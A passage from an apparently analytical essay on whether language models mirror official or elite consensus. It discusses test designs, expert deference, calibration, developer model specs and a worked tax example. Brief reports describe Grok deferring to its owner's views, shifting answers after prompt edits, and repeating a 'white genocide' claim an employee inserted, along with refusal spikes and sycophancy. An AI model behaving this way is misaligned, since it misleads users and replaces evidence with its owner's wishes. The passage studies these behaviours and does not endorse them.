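New evidence is the most serious threat to this test, because it can change officials' positions and a model's answers at the same time. Including expert opinion in the regression helps only if the surveys are recent enough to reflect the new evidence. Cases like the CDC page are better, because officials changed position on a known date and cited no new evidence. Researchers could also run the calculation with false dates, several months before officials changed position. If b₁ is just as large then, something other than official debate is changing the answers.

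Reverse causation is a smaller problem in tests of a model than in tests of the press. Congress may respond to newspapers, but it is much less likely to have changed its position because of what a chatbot told people.

Changes in later training are harder to rule out. Metaxa and Engler cite research in which exposing models to diverse viewpoints after pretraining led them to summarise several views instead of taking one side. A developer that did this between two versions would widen the range of answers on every issue, even if officials' positions stayed the same. The date term in the regression can account for a change that affects all issues equally, but not one that affects only the most politically sensitive issues, which are likely to be the ones on which officials have changed position. For open models, researchers could also compare the pretrained versions.

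A model may also refuse to answer, and a test should count refusals separately because they present no positions. Metaxa and Engler run AI Watchman, a system that asks models the same questions on hundreds of topics every week. It recorded a rise in GPT-5's refusals on abortion in September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill to restrict abortion medication. The rate returned to normal a week later. Metaxa and Engler caution that this doesn't prove a causal link. The rise shouldn't be counted as indexing, which would predict a wider range of views during an open debate.

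Small differences in wording can change a model's answer more than any change in Congress does. Using many wordings, and the same ones at every date, reduces this problem. Researchers should also choose their issues, questions and codes in advance, so that they can't pick the wordings that happen to show an effect. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of how models respond to different prompts, describes its preregistered plan and its departures from that plan.

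Few teams could afford to have people code hundreds of thousands of answers, so they would probably use a model instead. That model might share the bias the test is meant to detect. If it has learned to treat a view as unserious, it may overlook an argument for that view or code it as dismissed. Vincent, Shi and Fang (2026), in *LLM Performance Benchmark for Journalistic Source Annotations*, tested 13 models on the related task of finding statements that reporters had attributed to sources in 43 news stories. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 80% accuracy. All the models did better at identifying a source's name and title, but none scored above 56% at finding the text that explained why the reporter had included the source. Current models may well be more accurate.

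A coding model with a constant bias can still detect a change. Suppose it misses a fifth of the critics' arguments and none of the officials'. It would measure a true share of 30% as about 26% and a true share of 5% as about 4%, so a 25-point fall would look like 21 or 22 points. A bias that changes between dates is a more serious problem. If an updated version of the coding model missed two-fifths of the critics' arguments, it would measure the same 30% share as about 20%, and an unindexed model would seem to have narrowed by about 5 points. Researchers should use one fixed version of the coding model for every date, and have people of varied politics check samples from both before and after officials changed their positions.

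### Keeping a record

Researchers can't go back and ask last year's chatbot a new question. Anyone who decided on 20 November 2025 to study the CDC page was already too late to collect a baseline from the chatbots people were using, including that week's search results. Metaxa and Engler argue for continuous monitoring partly for this reason. Models change without notice, their answers often disappear, and other software, such as filters and search tools, affects what users see. Chatbots also increasingly adapt to each user's history, so a record from a blank account may differ from what most people read.

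A model's answers can change within a day. According to Legum, on America.gov's first day, in the morning it contradicted Trump's claim about falling grocery prices, in the afternoon it refused the question, and by evening it was answering such questions again. A weekly check could have missed the refusal.

Daily monitoring is feasible on a large scale. Fortune (2025) reported that during the 2024 US presidential campaign, a team that included Sarah Cen asked a dozen models 12,000 election questions almost every day and collected more than 16 million answers. A test for indexing would need far fewer. Collecting 6,000 answers a week from each of ten models for a year would yield about 3.1 million.

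The cost is still high for a single university. *LLM Civic Discourse* suggests that institutions share the work, and Metaxa and Engler want legal protection for researchers in case AI companies sue to stop them. Most monitoring so far has focused on things other than indexing, such as refusals. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), for example, describes a real-time audit of how accurately six chatbots answered questions about current news.

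To be useful for studying indexing, such a record would need to include a running measure of official debate and cover many issues, since nobody knows which one officials will settle or reopen next. Its keepers should also save the full text of every answer and every page the model retrieved, because a view that later turns out to be missing may not be on the original list of positions.

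## When does elite consensus deserve deference?

Finding that a model follows elite consensus would not settle whether it should. Officials read intelligence reports and experts run studies, while most people do neither. It is often sensible to adopt their judgement in place of one's own because they are more likely to be right. Philosophers call this epistemic deference. But agreement among officials, experts or newspapers can be very strong evidence or hardly any, depending on how they came to agree.

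### How a novice can choose between experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and doesn't know enough to judge the subject directly. The novice can still look at the two experts' arguments, credentials, interests and track records, and at how many other experts agree with each.

A novice will find it hard to judge between disagreeing experts by their arguments, because only another expert could check most of the premises. The novice may notice that one expert rebuts every point the other makes and that the other rebuts none in return. Goldman thinks this is some evidence of greater expertise, but warns that a well-coached witness can seem better informed than he is.

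An expert's interests are easier to discover. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A bias that a whole field shares is harder to detect, since anyone the novice asks for a second opinion will probably have it too.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of whom to trust. In 2001, only someone who knew astronomy could work out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will be able to see whether there is one. A novice who has watched astronomers get many such predictions right can reasonably trust the next one, and extend some of that trust to the people those astronomers train. Officials seldom make predictions this easy to check. If a minister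 promises that sanctions will weaken a hostile government, but gives no date or measure of weakness, the public may never know whether the minister was right.

### Ten endorsements or one

Counting the experts on each side can mislead. Goldman argues that if a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, asking a hundred of them is no better than asking the guru.

Bayes' rule explains why. An expert's endorsement multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the probability that the expert would endorse it if it were true, divided by the probability that the expert would endorse it if it were false. When X has already endorsed the claim, a second endorsement from Y multiplies the odds by

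P(Y endorses, given that X did and the claim is true) ÷ P(Y endorses, given that X did and the claim is false)

If Y always follows X, the probability that Y agrees with X is 1 whether the claim is true or false, so Y's agreement doesn't change the odds that the claim is true. Goldman points out that the same holds if Y follows X only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as Y is no more likely to follow X when the claim is true than when it is false.

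Suppose a claim starts with odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, and ten newspapers endorse it. Each would be twice as likely to do so if the claim were true. If they investigated independently, the odds double ten times:

(1 ÷ 4) × 2¹⁰ = 256

If the odds that a claim is true start at 1 to 4 and each independent endorsement doubles them, ten such endorsements raise the odds to 256 to 1, making the claim 99.6% likely. If all ten endorsers repeat one briefing, the odds double only once, to 1 to 2, and the claim is still more likely false than true.

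Most real cases are in between. Suppose the first newspaper reports the briefing and each of the other nine does a little checking, so that it repeats a true claim 88% of the time and a false one 80% of the time. Each repetition then multiplies the odds by 1.1 instead of 2. All ten reports bring the odds to about 1.2 to 1, a probability of 54%.

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but defends the practice with qualifications. He denies that opinions that depend on other people's are always worthless, and argues that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. He still finds an important truth close to Goldman's principle, which he explains using economists' work on information cascades, in which people sensibly follow those who chose before them.

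For example, suppose ten analysts with open minds announce their conclusions in turn, and each has a private clue that is right two times in three. If the first two say yes, the third should say yes even if her own clue points to no, because two clues outweigh one. So should everyone after her. None of them follows the others blindly, but the ten announcements contain only two clues' worth of evidence. They multiply the odds of yes by 4, while ten independent clues pointing to yes would multiply them by 1,024.

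The philosopher Jennifer Lackey went further in 2013 and argued that dependent opinions tend to add support when they come from rational people. Barnett (2019), in *Belief Dependence*, illustrates her argument with students taking a logic exam. If Chad copies Beth's answer without thinking, his answer adds nothing, but he isn't forming his belief rationally. If he first checks her answer, or considers whether she is good at logic, his agreement is some evidence that she is right.

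Barnett replies that the value of Chad's agreement depends on whether an observer could have predicted his answer from Beth's. His agreement is informative if he might have rejected her answer, but it adds nothing if the observer already knew that he trusted her and would copy her.

The problem can arise even when nobody copies. Barnett imagines millions of people who judge a chicken's sex by its strut and one person who judges it by its head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If the millions judge a chicken male and the one person judges it female, it is equally likely to be either, because only two methods are involved.

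### Agreement and silence in the news

Barnett's test is useful for news because readers can apply it without tracing who copied whom. They can ask whether ten newspapers would have printed an official's claim even if it were false. If reporters index their coverage to official debate, the newspapers probably would have, as long as no other official disputed the claim. A newspaper that sent a reporter to check the claim provides more evidence than one that only repeated it.

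Indexing also affects what a reader can infer from an absence of critics. Suppose a policy is as likely to be sound as unsound. If legislators could object without penalty, they might all stay quiet about a sound policy 90% of the time and about an unsound one 10% of the time. Their silence would make the odds 9 to 1 that the policy is sound. But if they could lose their seats for objecting, they might all stay quiet about an unsound policy 60% of the time, and their silence would make the odds only 3 to 2.

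The House vote on contra aid was closer to the second case. According to Bennett, the chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee called the White House's campaign "outrageous", and House members of both parties denounced it as "red-baiting". Readers who noticed criticism of contra aid fading from the *Times* that summer could infer something about the coming election but very little about Nicaragua.

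The same problem affects a model's training text. Pretraining has no step that counts ten reports of one briefing as a single source, and removing duplicate pages doesn't catch rewritten versions of the same report. Models may learn from context that news outlets repeat each other, but they probably don't discount repetition enough, given the experiments in which one social media user's repeated claim outweighed a government agency's.

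Asking several chatbots is a poor way to check an answer. If their developers trained them on much the same text, they may share the same errors, and their agreement may be little better evidence than one answer.

### Should an authority's belief replace one's own reasons?

Goldman's novice treats an expert's opinion as evidence. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends a stronger form of deference, which Lackey (2018) describes and criticises in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*. On Zagzebski's view, an authority's belief gives a person a preemptive reason, which replaces her other reasons instead of adding to them. For example, a driver who accepts the authority of the law stops at a red light without weighing the law against her hurry, even though she knows she is late.

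The main argument for this view, which Zagzebski takes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, is about track records. Suppose an authority gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, a novice gets 70, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on about 34 questions, and the authority will be right on 27 of those. If the novice always defers, she gets 90 right. If she keeps her own answer in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, she gets about 80.

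Zagzebski also cites experiments in which rats and people predict whether a light will flash green or red. If it flashes green 75% of the time, rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People tend to choose green 75% of the time, so they are right only 62.5% of the time.

Lackey's main objection is that preemption leaves people defenceless against an authority who is badly wrong. Suppose a woman accepts her pastor as an authority on morality, and he tells her that women are morally inferior to men. Preemption makes it rational for her to believe him, whatever evidence she has. Zagzebski answers that an outrageous claim can make a person stop regarding the speaker as an authority, as when a doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour. Lackey responds that the prescription seems outrageous only in light of the patient's other knowledge, which preemption requires the patient to set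 aside.

The argument from track records doesn't require preemption either. The novice does even better if she defers except when she knows the authority is wrong. If she can recognise three of the seven questions that only she gets right, she gets 93. Lackey prefers to treat experts as advisers, as a jury does when it hears experts from both sides, and to judge them partly by how well they explain their reasons.

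Preemption is also risky because an authority can change its position for reasons unrelated to the evidence. People who had relied only on the CDC about vaccines and autism had no grounds for rejecting what its new page said in November 2025, unlike people who also knew something about the studies.

### Language models as a technocratising force

If experts are usually worth listening to, a technology that spreads their views could do a lot of good. In *Pro-social media*, Matthews distinguishes media that push people's views of reality apart, such as the printing press and social media, from media that bring them together. His main example of the second kind is American network television. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at dinner time showed one of three newscasts.

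Matthews expects language models to bring people together too, because they give much the same answer to everyone who asks. After an immigration agent in Minneapolis shot and killed Renee Good in her car in January 2026, he writes, people on X asked Grok whether she had been trying to run the agent over. Grok answered that she hadn't, which displeased many conservatives, and Matthews says that rival chatbots give similar answers. He is less sure about sycophancy, which could lead a chatbot to support one user's delusions while it corrects everyone else's.

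In that case there was a video anyone could watch. On policy questions, convergence is only as good as the view people converge on, as Matthews acknowledges. The networks relied overwhelmingly on official sources, and he describes the consensus they produced as limited and slanted. In 1961, the head of CBS fired the correspondent Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, civil rights activists who were challenging segregation on buses. Matthews writes that the same comments would have been fine a few years later. The country's mood had changed by then, though the case for desegregating buses was much the same.

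Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* notes that the word "technocratising" comes from *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, an essay the philosopher Dan Williams published on 3 March 2026. According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, Williams thinks that social media helped populists mainly by exposing voters to widespread opinions that elites didn't share, and that language models shift influence back towards experts.

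Williams compares this to a proposal by the American journalist Walter Lippmann, who argued about a century ago that the modern world was too vast for anyone to understand first-hand. Lippmann wanted "intelligence bureaus" to assemble the facts by scientific methods and explain them to citizens and policymakers. In Hvylya's summary, Williams thinks commercial chatbots are now fulfilling this vision by accident, and that they have some advantages over human experts because they can answer each person's particular question, stay patient with sceptics and avoid condescension.

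These advantages fit Lackey's idea of an adviser better than Zagzebski's idea of an authority. A parent who doubts that a vaccine is safe can ask a chatbot about the studies and raise objections, instead of taking the conclusion on trust. But if the chatbot learned its explanation from the same sources as its conclusion, the explanation may repeat those sources' mistakes.

The number of articles making this argument is a poor guide to its strength, because some of them draw on each other. Williams builds on Matthews, as another article in Hvylya explains, and Matthews quotes Williams. *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) is a newspaper column about Williams's thesis. Burn-Murdoch's analysis adds more because it includes new data, although from simulated users.

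### What deference could cost

Williams concedes that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong". One reason, according to RadicalxChange's *Why I Am Not A Technocrat* (2019), is that experts' formal methods always leave out important considerations, which are often related to the limited experience of the groups that developed the methods. *Will AI Revive the Centre?* argues that language models express conventional wisdom, so they will be wrong wherever it is wrong.

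Expert error alone isn't a good reason to stop deferring. A novice who is right 70% of the time shouldn't ignore an authority who is right 90% of the time just because the authority is wrong the other 10% of the time. Expert mistakes are a stronger objection to deference if they all point in the same direction, because then the same people could lose out every time.

Williams also accepts that language models might reduce the diversity of opinion. This is a different kind of problem, because deference can help every individual and still harm the group. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question, each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. By Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all instead adopt the answer of a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, each person becomes more reliable, but the majority is right only 80%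 of the time.

*Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* discusses a more extreme possibility, that dependence among members could make a group less competent than the individuals in it. Real voters already share many errors because they follow the same news, so a chatbot would probably reduce their collective accuracy by less than the example suggests.

The critics also object to the word "moderate". *Will AI Revive the Centre?* argues that centrists welcome chatbots because they want to keep political debate within strict bounds, and that they wrongly assume expert and moderate views go together. It points out that traditional media undermined the expert consensus on climate change by airing lobbyists and sceptics for the sake of balance.

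This criticism is right about the word. In June 1986, the middle position in Congress on contra aid moved towards the White House's without decisive new evidence, so a model that aimed for the middle would have moved too. The criticism is less convincing about motives, since people can want chatbots to correct false claims about vaccines without wanting to silence the left. The author also concludes that chatbots push unorthodox views to the margins, but bases this on Burn-Murdoch's data, despite calling that data questionable in the same post.

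### Would Bennett's norm suit a model?

Bennett argued that journalists should give officials a privileged voice unless the officials' debate excludes a stable majority of the public or their conduct seems improper. In those cases, journalists should give prominence to other voices, such as polls, opposition groups and academics. Bennett drew on two American traditions. The Federalists wanted to protect government from the passions of the public, while Thomas Jefferson wanted a press that could hold government to account.

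By this standard, the *Times* was justified in indexing its coverage while the House resisted contra aid. Bennett argued that after electoral pressure broke the opposition, the press should have given more space to polls, interest groups and the members of Congress who still objected.

The norm of giving officials a privileged voice only partly suits a language model. Officials have that voice because voters chose them to make decisions, which doesn't make them more likely to be right. Their election is a good reason to start with their positions when a user asks what the government might do about a foreign war, but a poor reason to accept their account of who is winning. Newspapers also have limited space and must choose whose views to print, whereas a chatbot's user can always ask for more.

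The exceptions would also need to change. A stable majority is a reasonable check on whether officials represent the public, but a poll can't establish whether a vaccine causes autism. If officials and the public were both mistaken about vaccines in the same way, and nobody had acted improperly, scientists would get no special prominence under Bennett's norm. A model with users in many countries would also need a rule for whose majority counts.

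Somebody also has to decide when officials have acted improperly. An editor in 1986 could have decided this for one campaign in one country, but a developer would have to decide it for every government its users ask about, including those that regulate it or buy its products.

### When agreement is good evidence

Agreement is stronger evidence when people reached it independently. Researchers in several countries have looked for a link between vaccines and autism, using different data and different groups of children, so a flaw in one study is unlikely to affect all the others. If ten health agencies all relied on a single study, their agreement would add little evidence beyond that study.

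A consensus also deserves deference only if people were free to disagree with it. Hundreds of thousands of Chinese newspaper articles follow the central government's scripts, but their number is almost no evidence that the scripts are true. In a democracy, the pressure to conform is usually milder, such as the risk of losing an election, a grant or access to a source, and its effect is harder to estimate. It is a good sign when a few members of the group dissent openly and keep their jobs, so a consensus with some dissenters can be better evidence than a unanimous one.

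A record of correction is useful for a similar reason. Doctors once prescribed hormone therapy after menopause partly to prevent heart disease, and many stopped after the 2002 results of a large American trial showed that it didn't. This is evidence that doctors would also stop agreeing about other treatments if a good trial contradicted them, though it may look like a reason to trust doctors less. If a group has never changed its mind, a novice can't easily tell whether it has always been right or ignores evidence.

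The group also has to be competent to answer the question. Economists can estimate how much a tariff will raise the price of steel, and later prices will help show whether they were right. No later event will show in the same way whether protecting steelworkers' jobs was worth the cost to everyone else. Lackey quotes the philosopher Sarah McGrath, who argues that there is no independent check for moral expertise. Economists may still know the arguments on each side better than most people. Their consensus deserves a lot of deference on how a tariff will affect prices, but much less on whether the government should impose it.

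## What does honesty require of a model on contested questions?

How a model should describe a consensus to a user is a separate question from how far to trust that consensus. A model can lie, in the sense of giving an answer that contradicts its internal state. It can also be overconfident, or mislead with true sentences by leaving out positions. A model that indexes can be overconfident and misleading without ever lying.

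### Misleading without lying

Suppose officials agree that a set of sanctions is working, while experts are evenly divided. If asked whether the sanctions work, a model that learned about them mainly from news written after the officials agreed might answer, "Yes. The sanctions have weakened the government, and there is broad support for keeping them." This isn't a lie if nothing in the model's parameters contradicts it. But the "yes" is far too confident, and the answer doesn't tell the user that half the experts think the sanctions have failed.

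Research on lying doesn't cover this case. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's "default belief" as the answer it consistently gives as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. An answer that contradicts this belief, for example when the model plays a character who denies facts, counts as a lie. The researchers asked each question five times and discarded those with a wrong default answer, which made sense because they were testing whether a detector could recover knowledge the model had and was contradicting. But under their definition, a model that repeats its sources' mistakes would count as honest.

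Overconfidence is a failure of calibration. A model is calibrated if about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true, and likewise at other confidence levels. When officials agree before the evidence is in, an indexed model presents an open question as settled, which is false consensus. When officials reopen a question that researchers have settled, it presents the question as open, which is false balance. A model that followed American officials on vaccines and autism would have started presenting false balance in November 2025, although the evidence hadn't changed.

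Developers' definitions of deception mostly don't cover unintended omissions. OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025, the company's public rules for its models' behaviour, defines lying by omission as "deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth". Anthropic's constitution for Claude treats selective framing as deception when the aim is to create a false impression. An indexed model may leave information out unintentionally. Like the journalists who "just know" what counts as news, it gives the kind of answer its training has made likely.

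An omission is harder to excuse when the model has information about the missing view. GPT-4o mini left out such views when it played members of survey groups. A simple check is to ask a follow-up question such as "Who disagrees with this, and why?" If the model immediately describes several serious critics, it could have mentioned them in its first answer.

### Why accepted answers can't separate truth from consensus

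Training a model to be more accurate won't necessarily stop it from repeating a mistaken consensus. Suppose a developer rewards a model for matching the accepted answers to 1,000 questions, and 50 of those answers are wrong. A model that always gave the true answer would score 95%, while one that always gave the accepted answer would score 100%, so training would favour the second. Adding more questions of the same kind would only strengthen that preference.

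*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) studied an early form of this problem by testing models for "imitative falsehoods", false answers that models give because people often write them, such as the claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The large models of the time were much less truthful than humans. Lin, Hilton and Evans thought making models bigger was unlikely to help, since a bigger model can also be a better imitator.

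That result is old, and developers have since added a lot of training after the imitation stage. But the test could never separate truth from expert consensus, because every question had a supporting source and a model could do well by following reference works instead of folklore. If a reference work was wrong, a model would lose points for answering correctly.

Developers can partly avoid this by rewarding answers they can check without relying on anyone's opinion. A computer can verify a mathematical proof, and next month's inflation figure will show whether a forecast was right. But developers have no such check for whether sanctions are working.

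### Do internal measures of truth follow fact or common opinion?

Researchers have also looked for a sense of truth inside models. As a model processes a statement, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = θ · h

Here h is the list of activations and θ is the list of weights. Researchers choose the weights so that true statements score high and false ones score low. If such a probe measured truth, a developer could use it to detect when a model repeats a consensus view that its activations represent as false.

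*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found consistent "truth directions" only in more capable models. It cautions that probes probably capture an overlap between facts and widely accepted beliefs, because pretraining largely teaches models to imitate human text. "Paris is in France" is both true and widely believed, so a probe trained on statements like this can't distinguish truth from wide acceptance.

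One way to separate what is true from what people believe is to use beliefs that people held in the past. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes a truth probe that was tested on plain facts in chat format. It ranked true statements above false ones 92% of the time in Llama 3.3 70B and 99% in Qwen 3 8B. The researchers also trained a probe to identify what people in a past era believed. The two probes' directions were almost at right angles, so a statement's score on one barely predicts its score on the other.

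So models can represent "people believed this" separately from "this is true", at least for the past. But modern text describes old errors as errors, so a model can learn from today's consensus that an earlier one was wrong. It can't learn about mistakes that everyone still makes in the same way. The researchers also acknowledge that their truth probe may track how likely or coherent a statement sounds.

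Training text may be able to change what a probe scores as true. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers gave models false facts, either in the prompt or through further training on invented documents. Probes often scored these false facts as true, especially in multiple-choice questions. This is weak evidence on its own, because the probes tended to do the same in the original model, which suggests that they didn't work well in every format. It is more telling that warning the model that its training had included false facts weakened the claims from the prompt more than the claims from the documents. If the same is true of official claims in training text, asking a model to double-check its answer may do little to dislodge them.

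Contested questions are particularly hard for probes. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that existing probes place every statement on a single line from false to true, so they push contested claims toward true or false. A score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean 90% confidence either, since researchers often produce it by converting a raw score to a number between 0 and 1. For now, a developer can't reliably use a probe to check whether a model is overstating its confidence about sanctions.

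### What developers tell their models

Developers' written norms matter because they are the most direct statement of what a model should do when truth and consensus might differ.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that a model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and practice, so the detailed rules from October 2025 are still a useful guide to OpenAI's approach.

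In those rules, OpenAI separated factual questions from moral ones. On factual questions, models should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, they should generally give context without taking a stance, except on fundamental violations of human rights such as slavery. They should also avoid "false neutrality" where no valid opposing view exists. OpenAI also argued that refusing to discuss a polarising topic "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative".

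The difficulty is how much attention to give each view. OpenAI told its models to divide attention according to views' "level of acceptance and evidential support". Acceptance and evidence can conflict. Suppose most officials accept a view with little evidence behind it, while a few researchers defend one with strong evidence. If acceptance counts for more, and it means acceptance by officials, the rule amounts to proportional indexing. If evidence counts for more, the researchers' view should get more attention. The rule doesn't specify which counts for more, or whose acceptance it means.

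The section on objectivity also has no separate rule for cases where an official body contradicts the evidence. "Strongest scientific support" suggests a model should follow the evidence, but the same passage recommends "reliable sources", and a model could reasonably treat the CDC as one. OpenAI's examples of settled questions don't help much, because hardly anyone disputes that the Earth is round or that tall people should be allowed to play sports. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to show a model what to do in difficult cases.

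Anthropic's January 2026 constitution relies more on judgement. Anthropic wants Claude to be reticent about its opinions mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should generally say so plainly, even if some people won't like it, and it should follow the evidence even when that means disagreeing with experts. This is a better guide to the CDC case than a rule about reliable sources, because a change of official position doesn't make the evidence less clear. But Claude still has to judge whether the evidence is clear, and it learned what clear evidence looks like from text that may already reflect a consensus.

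xAI has given Grok much more specific instructions about the media. It puts them in a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question. In July 2025, the prompt told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid "politically incorrect" views if they were substantiated, according to Fortune (2025). An earlier version had warned against automatically deferring to mainstream authority or media. For contentious topics, Grok 4 was supposed to look for sources "representing all parties and stakeholders", as The Decoder reported.

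Of the three companies' norms, xAI's deal most directly with how indexed news gets into a model's answers. But they don't explain how to recognise a contentious topic, and distrusting newspapers doesn't show which other sources are right. When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Elon Musk, xAI's owner, had said. Willison recounts that xAI responded by adding a line that required answers to come from Grok's independent analysis.

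Grok's answers could also change quickly without new evidence. According to The Decoder's account of a New York Times analysis, Grok answered on 8 July 2025 that there were "potentially infinite" genders. By 11 July, when xAI told it not to "blindly trust" sources such as the mainstream media, it called that idea "subjective fluff" and answered that there were two. Research on gender can't have changed much in three days, so Grok was probably following its developer's instructions.

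None of these documents guarantees how a model will behave. *SpecEval* (2025) describes significant gaps between developers' specifications and their models' behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the new Spec.

### One policy question, four answers

The 2025 Spec includes the sample question "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?" OpenAI's approved answer gives arguments for higher taxes, such as revenue for public services, and arguments against, such as lower investment. It concludes that the decision involves balancing revenue, economic effects and values. The answer would probably score well on a test of even-handedness, but it doesn't estimate how much money a tax rise would bring in.

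Suppose a government plans to raise its top rate of income tax. The treasury forecasts an extra $10 billion a year, and the leaders of both main parties accept that figure. A few legislators insist that the increase will bring in nothing because the rich will leave. Three independent studies of earlier increases found that those increases brought in 70%, 80% and 90% of the official forecasts. A user asks a model how much the planned increase will bring in.

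| Type of answer | What the model might answer |
|---|---|
| Official line as fact | The tax rise will bring in $10 billion a year. |
| False balance | Supporters expect $10 billion a year, while opponents expect nothing because the rich will leave. The question remains controversial. |
| Attributed consensus | The treasury forecasts $10 billion a year, and both main parties accept this. In three studies, earlier rises brought in 70% to 90% of the forecast. Critics argue that this one will raise nothing because the rich will leave. |
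| Calibrated judgement | Probably about $8 billion a year, although the past is an imperfect guide. Raising nothing is very unlikely. |

The official line is short and correctly reports the government's number. Treasury forecasts also deserve some weight, because treasuries have tax records that few others can see. But this answer states a forecast as fact. If the earlier rises are a good guide, it overstates the revenue by about a quarter, and the user has no reason to suspect this.

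A falsely balanced answer at least shows that someone objects, but it gives the treasury's forecast and the legislators' claim equal standing, although no study supports the legislators' claim. A user who split the difference would expect $5 billion, which is less than even the most pessimistic study implies. The answer also leaves out the studies, which are the most useful evidence available.

Attributed consensus lets the user see where each claim comes from and check it. It also shows that agreement between the parties isn't the same as evidence. But the user has to combine three different figures, and someone in a hurry may remember only the first. The critics' claim also comes last and isn't assessed, so some of the false balance remains.

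Only the calibrated judgement answers the question directly. But it leaves out the disagreement with the treasury, and the user has to trust the model's reasoning. Three studies are a small basis for an estimate, and this tax rise could differ from earlier ones in important ways.

A good answer would combine the last two: "The treasury forecasts $10 billion a year, but earlier rises brought in 70% to 90% of what was forecast, so about $8 billion is more likely. Some legislators expect no extra revenue, but none of these studies supports that." If the user then asks whether the tax rise is a good idea, the model can keep its estimate and explain that the answer also depends on how much the user values public services, fairness and lower taxes.

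### Can attribution become an evasion?

An ABC News executive defended the segment with the red map of Cuba by appealing to attribution, and a model could defend its answers the same way. "The treasury forecasts $10 billion" is true even if the forecast is bad, so a model could avoid most errors by attributing every claim, but its answers would often be useless.

An answer in the form "agencies hold X; the evidence is Y; critics argue Z" avoids this only if the model assesses for itself what the studies found and how good they are. If all it knows about the studies comes from the treasury's summary, Y may just be X in different words. A model with web search should therefore look for the studies themselves, particularly when the agency has an interest in the result.

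### Being wrong at scale

Giving models more freedom to disagree with a consensus is dangerous because a popular chatbot could give millions of people the same bad advice about vaccines that a newspaper columnist might give to thousands. One person could also cause a model to spread such claims. In May 2025, an xAI employee acting alone added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa to Grok's prompt, and Grok repeated the idea in public.

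How sure a model should be before it advises people against a consensus depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose that correcting a mistaken consensus does an amount of good *b*, and wrongly rejecting a correct one does an amount of harm *c*. If the model is right with probability *p*, advising against the consensus is worthwhile on average when

*p* > *c* ÷ (*b* + *c*)

If wrongly rejecting the consensus would do as much harm as correctly rejecting it would do good, the model needs to be more than 50% sure that the consensus is wrong before rejecting it. If the harm would be four times the benefit, the model needs to be more than 80% sure. The threshold should be high for advice about childhood vaccines.

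This is a good reason to be cautious about giving advice, but a weaker reason to hide uncertainty. A model that assigns a 30% chance to a consensus being wrong can recommend following it and still mention the doubt. Repeating the consensus can also be unsafe, since a chatbot can spread a mistaken consensus to millions of people. Experts are more likely to notice when a model contradicts them than when it repeats their mistake.

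### Who gets on the list?

Any answer that lists several views needs a rule for choosing them. If the rule is to include every view that an influential official holds, the model tracks elite opinion by design. If the model instead includes the views in reliable published sources, it omits whatever the press has left out, as Wikipedia can on recent events. Including any view with enough public support would bring in popular opinions that officials ignore, but it would also bring popular errors into answers about medicine. Requiring support from qualified experts would keep out many of those errors, but it wouldn't work for questions about values.

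In the tax example, some campaigners might want to tax wealth instead of income. If no legislator supports them, a model that takes its list of options from official debate will leave out their proposal. The model doesn't need to mention a wealth tax when the user asks how much revenue the income tax increase would bring in. But if the user asks how the government should raise $10 billion, leaving it out hides an option.

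OpenAI's definition of lying by omission suggests a better rule if it is extended to accidental omissions. Under this rule, a model should include a view if leaving it out would materially change the user's understanding. Whether it would depends on the question and the strength of the argument for the view, not on the rank of the people who hold it. The rule would exclude most fringe claims, unless the user is likely to have heard them and needs to know why they are wrong.

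The rule can't help with a view the model has never encountered, and a model that learned from indexed text may underestimate how much a missing view matters. The model would reduce both problems by searching for the best arguments against its draft answer, provided that critics have published them somewhere it can search.
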